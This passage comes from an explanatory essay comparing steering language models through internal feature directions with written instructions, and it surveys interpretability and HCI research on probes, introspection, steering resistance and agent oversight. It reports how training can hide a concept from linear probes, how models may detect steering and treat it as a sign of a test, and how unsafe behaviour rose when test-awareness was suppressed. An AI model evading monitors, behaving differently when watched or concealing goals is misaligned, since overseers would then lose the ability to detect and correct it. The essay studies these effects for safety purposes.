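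A new linear probe can't always recover the concept, because training can encode it as a product. Suppose c is 1 for half of all texts and −1 for the rest, depending on their subject, and s is 1 if an unwanted concept is present and −1 if it is absent. If an activation contains c and the product h = cs, the average of h is zero whether or not the concept is present. A linear probe therefore can't detect the concept, but a small network could by computing ch = s. Fel and colleagues saw something close to this in a toy network when they repeatedly found and removed the concept's direction, at least once every ten training steps. A linear probe explained at most 1.4 percent of the variation in the concept, while a small nonlinear probe explained 99 percent. The toy network still used the concept to get its answers right.

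They reply that the risk is real but that researchers can study and measure it. Each form of circumvention they found left a trace that a suitable probe could detect. They also point out that ordinary training can make models harder to monitor, for example when developers adjust rewards in response to cheating they have noticed. They don't claim to have found every form of circumvention, and they leave open whether the favourable results will hold for frontier models.

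That seems a fair answer to the claim that nobody should train this way, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to rely on the probe after training. A new probe needs labelled examples, which were easy to get here because opening a file is visible. For the Countdown tests, the team got the examples by feeding the original model's runs through the trained models. The results show that the trained models still represent a forbidden request differently when one appears in their input, but not that a probe would catch a model that had learned to cheat in a way its commands don't reveal.

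### What the answer depends on

A dial's setting shows how much someone adjusted a feature, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Suppose an employer tells a model to ignore gender when scoring résumés. The model might never mention gender and still give women lower scores. Turning down a gender feature might help, but the employer would still have to check whether the scores depended on gender in some other way.

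Fel and colleagues tried to measure and penalise this dependence directly. One of their measures multiplies the reading on a direction by how much the output changes when that reading goes up by one. If a résumé has a reading of 2 on gender, and each extra unit lowers the score by 0.3, the measure is −0.6. Training then penalises its square, 0.36. The model can still represent gender, which it may need to get pronouns right, as long as the score doesn't depend on it.

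They tested this on sycophancy, measured by how often a model changes its answer to a factual question when a user objects. OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during a stage of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. An AI judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1 percent of the pairs, and removing suspicious pairs helped only slightly. Penalising dependence on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before this stage while preserving the gains on standard exams. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights.

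This is better evidence than the Countdown experiment that a model's internals are reliable, because reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. But the penalty covers only the chosen direction. If the gender direction doesn't respond to the name of a women's college, a model could pass the test and still rate that college's graduates lower.

### Noticing the push

A dial would bypass a model's cooperation most completely if the model couldn't tell that somebody had turned it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, in which some models could occasionally tell. Lindsey computed a direction for each of 50 words by taking a model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. The prompt explained that researchers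 might inject a thought into the model's activations, and asked whether it noticed one.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. The same injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it toward agreement.

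The model failed in most trials, sometimes in odd ways. With the direction for "ocean" turned up, it denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The model did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept.

Injection could also change the model's account of its own behaviour. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the direction for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. A person with access to the activations can therefore get a model to claim words that somebody else wrote. A written instruction could make a model make the same false claim,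 but anyone with the full transcript could read the instruction.

Asking a model directly may underestimate how often it can detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected them in 10.8 percent of trials at one injection strength. After the researchers removed the direction for refusal, detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They suspect that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses true reports. They also found features that respond to pushes in many directions and suppress the features that normally produce the answer "No". This mechanism was absent before instruction training. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

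These results matter for safety tests that steer a model to see how it behaves, because a model that detects the steering may take it as a sign of a test. Models can suspect a test without saying so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6.

### Getting back on topic

Some models even recover from steering while it continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated SAE features. In one case, steering made Llama-3.3-70B write about standing, sitting and lying down when it had been asked to explain probability. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation.

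Llama restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of steered runs. About half of the restarts improved the answer, for a recovery rate of 3.8 percent. Four smaller models stayed below 1 percent. None of the models restarted in 7,892 runs without steering. The count includes only recoveries that the model announced, so it could have missed others.

A model that shows "resistance" to steering may just be responding to its own bad answer, though the word might suggest that it detects interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the off-topic openings to Llama without any steering. Llama restarted more often than it did under steering, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded, so the text alone was evidently enough to trigger a correction.

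It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. When the team gave the steered model an on-topic opening written without steering, the relevance of what followed rose from 8.7 to 30.4 out of 100, compared with 54.5 after the model's own corrections. So having relevant text to continue from explains only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may help more than an ordinary opening does, or something inside the model may counteract the steering. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

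A written instruction can also counteract a dial. When the prompt told Llama to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, the recovery rate rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. This resistance would be useful against someone tampering with a model's activations, but it would also interfere with steering meant for safety. McKenzie and colleagues note that the model can't distinguish between the two.

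Training a model to detect steering doesn't necessarily help it resist. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, without false alarms. Another model rarely detected directions that differed much from those in its training, so it had not become a general detector of tampering. When the researchers steered five of the models toward specific wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often than before the fine-tuning. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent.

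Awareness of steering doesn't necessarily make a model easier to control. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced gibberish, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent. The extra training also damaged other safeguards. Even without steering, Qwen complied with 23 percent of harmful requests, up from 1 percent before the training. It is safer to conclude that reporting steering and counteracting it are separate abilities.

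A dial can also fail without anything that looks like resistance. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found that ordinary steering directions computed from contrasting examples shift behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They trace this to a small part of each direction along which the model's response changes very sharply. Steering along that part alone reversed the intended effect in 53 to 100 percent of cases. The part makes up only 1 to 5 percent of the direction's squared length, so removing it barely changes the direction and leaves at least 97 percent of its length.

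A dial bypasses a model's cooperation in the sense that the model can't prevent a number from being added to its activations. But the later layers still turn the changed activations into an answer, and they can weaken or reverse the change, or the model can counteract it in the text it writes. A person who turns a dial knows that the activations were changed but still has to check how that affected the answer.

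### Who can read the control?

Almost anyone can read "ask before spending more than $500" and have a good idea of what its writer wanted. A steering direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and an outsider can't tell what it is for without a label. Its maker may have provided one, but an inspector would want to check that the label is accurate.

The sycophancy experiments show that such a check can fail badly. Fel and colleagues built a direction that let them vary how often the model changed its answer after a challenge, from never to 90 percent of the time. They then had another language model, which wasn't told the direction's purpose, label it at every layer from the words on which its reading was highest. Most of the labels described formatting, stock phrases or the boundaries between passages, and only labels from the first eight layers mentioned agreement. An inspector who relied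 on the labels would probably have passed the direction as a harmless formatting control.

McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem with 26 features they linked to self-correction. Some of the automatic labels didn't fit that role. Roughly half the features were more active on off-topic answers, and the rest on relevant ones. Switching off all 26 reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off comparable random features did not reduce it. This showed that the group contributed to recovery, which the researchers could not have learned from the labels alone.

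Labels can be good enough to act on when somebody can test the result. In another of Goodfire's experiments, a model learned to recognise a collapsed lung from X-rays in which every affected patient had a chest drain and nobody else did, so it could succeed by looking for the drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. An AI agent labelled SAE features and picked out those that seemed to show drains or other misleading clues. In several versions of the method, penalising the model for relying on these features raised accuracy on the worst-served group of patients from 33 percent to at least 56 percent. Training on balanced data achieved 56 percent. The team could confirm the improvement because it had X-rays of patients with and without drains.

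Users normally don't see the system prompt, though. A shop could secretly tell its assistant to recommend the house brand, or adjust the assistant's internal features to make it favor that brand. The customer would see the same kind of recommendations either way, so for them the instruction is no more honest than the dial.

Outsiders can check a written instruction more easily than a steering direction. If an employee leaks the prompt or a court orders the shop to produce it, a journalist or judge can read the sentence about the house brand. To check a steering direction, they would also need the right model, the layer, the strength and somebody who can run tests. A customer might even get the assistant to repeat its system prompt, since the prompt is part of the text it is processing, unless its training or instructions prevent this. Asking the assistant about a steering direction is less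 likely to work, given the 2 answers out of 50 in Lindsey's open-ended test.

A prompt shows only what somebody asked the model to do. The Countdown prompt included a clear rule against opening the file, but the model trained on ordinary rewards opened it every time. With either kind of control, an inspector has to test the model's behaviour. The inspector can compare the same model with a steering direction on and off, or with and without an instruction in the prompt. A penalty applied during training can't be switched off afterwards, so an outsider would need the training records, or a copy of the model from before the penalty, to find out what it changed.

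## Does adjusting the internals keep people in charge of the work?

Even when a control works and outsiders can inspect it, the person using it may have little say over what gets done. To be in charge of a piece of work, people have to choose its aim and see what is happening early enough to change it. Some people hope that internal controls will help, because users make each change themselves instead of handing over a request and waiting. The idea is much older than language models and comes from research on how people use computer screens.

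Comparing two jobs is the easiest way to judge whether adjusting a model's internals keeps people in charge of the work. A writer revising a paragraph with a chatbot can read the whole result in under a minute, but a manager overseeing a coding agent that spends a day moving a database can read only a small part of what it does.

### Acting on the thing itself

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term direct manipulation for systems that keep the object of interest in view and let people act on it by pointing or pressing buttons. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and people see its effect immediately.

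In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) tried to explain why such systems feel natural. Most earlier interfaces worked like a conversation, in which the user describes what should happen to things that only the computer can reach. Direct manipulation instead gives the user a small world to act in. In the program they describe, an analyst who sees two clusters of points on a chart can circle one and use it as a new set of data, rather than having to describe which points belong together. They call the resulting feeling direct engagement. It requires a system that responds without delay, except where the task itself involves one, because rapid feedback makes people stop noticing the computer.

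They also explained what direct manipulation does badly. A script usually handles a repetitive job better, and pointing makes it hard to distinguish one object from its whole class. Users who act by hand are also responsible for precision. People who give up conversation give up descriptions too, and "in some contexts, there is great power in descriptions." The instruction "leave the live system alone" is one such description, and it covers every action the agent might consider, including ones the manager never imagined.

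A feature dial only partly fits the account given by Hutchins and colleagues. The writer cares about the paragraph, but a slider labelled "Formality" acts on the model, which then writes a new paragraph. The writer sets a number instead of choosing a word, but the model is still an intermediary. Hutchins and colleagues say the ordinary screen editor, where people type and delete characters in place, meets their conditions. By that standard, the most direct way to change the paragraph is to edit it. Software can offer something similar for generated text without changing the model's activations. For example, Mallavarapu and Gu mention DirectGPT, which lets people apply an edit to one part of a model's answer.

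The choice of interface may also affect how people see their own role. In *Direct manipulation*, an excerpt from a retrospective on the Xerox Star computer, Johnson and Roberts suggest that direct manipulation encourages people to see a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to see it as an assistant, agent or coworker. Someone using a tool may feel more responsible for the result, and Shneiderman made responsibility his main argument.

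### Sliders against software agents

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two public debates between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who built software agents. Shneiderman wanted people to understand what they see, predict what their actions will do, and take responsibility for the outcome. He showed FilmFinder, which plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. When the user dragged a slider for film length or chose a category, the chart changed within a tenth of a second.

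He argued that people also notice things this way that nobody would have programmed an agent to look for. His team had charted 4,700 young offenders by age and the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Some points formed unexpected lines, which the team first took for a bug. The lines turned out to be groups of people arrested for drug possession on the same day.

Maes thought this approach would not scale. "We cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons," she said. She argued that the World Wide Web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a chart, that most of its users had no training, and that people had more to keep track of than they could handle. When people have too much work, she said, they delegate. She preferred to leave the details of repairing her car to a mechanic, however good the controls were.

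One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and keep the price high until near the deadline. Exact numbers, limits and deadlines like these are hard to express by adding feature directions together.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", like the software that adjusts a car's engine, provided that the driver can still predict what the pedal does. Feature dials don't clearly meet his condition, because their effects can be hard to predict. When Anthropic tested a gender-bias feature, it affected age bias more than gender bias.

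Maes said she had chosen tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Asked about cockpits and hospitals, Shneiderman said operators who don't know what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. Neither of them was defending an agent that works alone on a company's database.

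### Steering a model that has no aims of its own

In 2023, several AI safety researchers proposed "cyborgism", a way of using a language model's knowledge without turning the model into an agent. A model trained only to predict text has no stable goal and will continue almost any document in almost any direction. Developers usually treat this as a fault and train it away, but the researchers proposed leaving the model as it is and having a person supply the goal.

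Its main example was Loom, a program that shows several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The writer keeps a promising branch, cuts the others, and can return to any earlier point to generate more. Each choice is small, visible, and reversible. The researchers also suggested finding internal variables that affect the text and letting the writer control them, but Loom itself works entirely through text. So a person can steer a model closely without adjusting its internals.

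The researchers avoided agents for two reasons. An agent's own preferences would influence the work at many points, in ways that people can't easily see, and making models better at pursuing goals brings dangerous agents closer. They admitted that their own approach could also lead to agents. A record of someone's choices between branches is good data for training a model to make those choices, and automating them would always be tempting because it saves so much time.

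Critics questioned whether the person is the only one steering. Suppose a writer produces a 1,000-word text in steps of 50 words and picks from four continuations each time. The writer makes 20 choices and reads 4,000 words, while the model generates every word within each continuation. The writer still decides the text's direction, but only from the continuations the model has offered. Reading them all is also slow, so critics expected that agents working alone would overtake people working with a model in this way. Developers have since put most of their effort into agents.

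### The writer's menu

Feature dials limit the writer's choice in a similar way. DimSteer's software selects which sliders to offer, and the writer picks from them. Auto Steer also chose the settings.

| Decision | With a written instruction | With DimSteer's sliders |
|---|---|---|
| What could change | The writer, before each revision | The software, before the writer sees a slider, though the writer can add one |
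| How far to go | The model, when it interprets a phrase such as "a bit more formal" | The writer, by moving the slider |
| Which words change | The model, as it rewrites | The model, as it rewrites |
| Whether to keep the result | The writer, after reading it | The writer, after reading it |

The slider lets the writer control the degree of a feature, but the software partly decides which features the writer considers. If Paul Slovic is right that people construct their preferences from the options in front of them, whoever chooses the options also has some influence over what people want. Hutchins and colleagues warned that as people learn to think in an interface's terms, some intentions may never occur to them. For example, a writer who sees sliders for Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance may spend ten minutes adjusting how a storm is described without asking whether the scene needs one.

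Mallavarapu and Gu call each slider an "interface hypothesis", a guess that the writer can test, ignore or set back to zero. They also show how much the sampled drafts differed along each axis, and point out that this number doesn't measure confidence in the label. A chatbot's list of written suggestions would shape the writer's choices as much as the sliders do.

DimSteer is much slower than Shneiderman wanted. After a writer moved a slider, the new text took 14.9 seconds on average to arrive, about 150 times the tenth of a second he asked for. Creating a slider that the writer had named took 19.4 seconds. The prototype ran on a single modest graphics processor, so better hardware would shorten the wait. But with a delay this long, the writer makes a request and waits for an answer, much as in a chat. This may be one reason participants in the DimSteer study split almost evenly over which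 tool gave them more control.

The argument for adjusting internal features with dials holds up fairly well when a writer is working on a single paragraph. The writer can see the whole text, undo a change and try another setting in 15 seconds. A side effect does little harm, because the writer will probably notice it before anyone else reads the paragraph.

### The manager's day

Agents now take on much longer jobs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A manager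 would want an agent to succeed far more often than half the time, but the result suggests that agents can sometimes complete jobs that would take a skilled person a day or two.

Suppose the agent moving the database takes 600 actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. If the manager needs 30 seconds to read and approve each action, overseeing one agent takes five hours a day, and overseeing two takes ten. A manager with several agents therefore can't direct every action personally, whether by written instructions or by adjusting internal features, and has to delegate some of the work, as Maes expected.

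| Moment | With a written instruction | With a feature dial |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The manager states the task, the exceptions and the limits | Someone with access picks a feature and a strength, and the manager still has to state the task in words |
| At each ordinary step | The agent chooses the action | The agent chooses the action, with the same push applied throughout |
| When a risky action comes up | The agent judges whether the instruction applies, and the manager decides if the agent asks | The agent follows its altered inclinations, and the manager decides if the agent asks |
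| After the run | The manager checks the result | The manager checks the result |

A caution dial might make the agent more likely to ask permission, but the manager would have trouble telling whether it had worked. The writer can compare two settings of Formality in half a minute, while the manager would see the dial's effect only when something risky came up, perhaps once a day. A practice run would show little, because reliably distinguishing a setting where the agent asks 80 percent of the time from one where it asks 95 percent would take dozens of trials at each. Developers can run those trials in advance, but then they are testing a product, and the manager isn't directly manipulating anything.

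Turning the dial back doesn't undo what the agent has already done either. If it has deleted a table or sent 200 customers the wrong email, resetting caution to zero changes only what it does next. People can restore the table from a backup if there is one, and a rule in the email software can hold messages until someone approves them. Both protections work equally well with instructions and dials, and they matter more than which control method is used.

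Steering a model's internal features may have the advantage of acting all day, while an instruction given in the morning is a few words among many thousands by the afternoon. There is little evidence that this helps. In the 20-turn conversations that Xenos and colleagues tested, steering eventually matched a system prompt but did not clearly outlast it, and those conversations were much shorter than a task of 600 actions.

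The research on direct manipulation may be more useful to the manager for its ideas about displays. In one example from Hutchins and colleagues, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If a gauge shows only the level, the operator has to watch it and work out the rate. A second gauge that shows the rate removes that work. A log of 600 commands is like the first gauge, because the manager has to read through it to work out whether anything has touched the live system. Software could show that on one line, beside a button that stops the agent. A probe on the model's activations could perhaps add a warning that the agent seems unsure, although somebody would have to check how often the warning was false.

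### Who has the dials?

Most people can't adjust a model's internal features because they reach language models through an interface that accepts only text, as Mishra and colleagues point out. If the coding agent runs on a closed model, the company that developed the model controls access to those features. The manager could adjust them only if the company allowed it, and would have to trust the company's account of what each one does.

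Developers use access to a model's internals for oversight. Mishra and colleagues recount a test at Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. When researchers steered it to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8 percent in one trial. An outside auditor who can only send prompts couldn't have run that test. Mishra and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that rigorous audits need internal access for this reason. In these cases, adjusting the internals keeps researchers and auditors better informed about the model, but not the manager or the writer.

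Anyone with suitable hardware can change an open model's activations. People without it can use Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that still listed steering among its tools after introducing a new interpretability engine in August 2026. Users pick a feature from the site's collection or supply a custom direction, then set the strength. They can also fix the random seed so that chance doesn't obscure a comparison. The tool works with chat and reasoning models, and programmers can use it through their own software. Goodfire, by contrast, had deprecated its steering demo and programming interface by February.

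Neuronpedia listed models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, among others. They included old, small models such as GPT-2 small as well as the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but all had public weights. The site didn't list Claude or the closed models behind ChatGPT. It also offered a search over more than 50 million features and directions, which is very useful for researchers but demanding for someone who just wants a warmer paragraph. A writer could experiment with a paragraph there. A manager whose company has bought a closed coding agent would learn something about steering in general but couldn't adjust that agent.

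### Asking the model to teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind offer a rival proposal. They suggest that people can learn how a model works by talking with it, which everyone can already do. They define agentic interpretability as a conversation in which the model actively helps someone understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and the person in turn forms a better picture of the model. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts.

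In one of their examples, a model tells its user that it understands a code base poorly and suggests adding documentation to its system prompt. Before the database job, a manager could similarly ask the agent which systems it counts as live and what it would do if a transfer got stuck halfway. The answers might expose a misunderstanding that the manager can fix with one sentence. Adjusting the agent's internal features to make it more cautious wouldn't reveal that it had the wrong list of systems.

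An agreeable explanation can still be wrong, so Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the person can predict the model better afterwards. For example, the manager could read 20 new situations, guess in which ones the agent would ask for permission, and compare the guesses with what it does. If the manager got 11 right before the conversation and 17 after it, the conversation probably taught the manager something. If the score stayed at 11, the manager only feels better informed, which may be worse than knowing nothing because the manager will check the agent's work less.

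Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave things out of its explanations, so they think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals. Even an honest model often can't explain why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers can use grammar without being able to state its rules. The model's representation of its user could also change its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways. The results are hard to measure because each person's questions affect the explanation they get. Kim and colleagues support the proposal mainly with arguments and hypothetical examples, and they don't compare people who talked to a model with people who didn't.

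They also suggest combining conversation with internal access, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would strengthen or switch off parts of the model while asking it to explain what changed, somewhat as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can see inside it, which should be difficult.

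But adjusting a model's internals can also change how it explains its own behavior. Lindsey's injections, for example, led Claude to say it had chosen a word that it hadn't. Researchers would have to check a model's explanations against runs without the adjustment, and against what it actually did.

This kind of work also needs access the manager doesn't have. The manager can at least ask for a written summary at the end of the conversation. Kim and colleagues recommend this so that people can compare and correct what they learned. A colleague who knows the database could read the summary before the agent starts and notice that it lists two live systems when the company has three.
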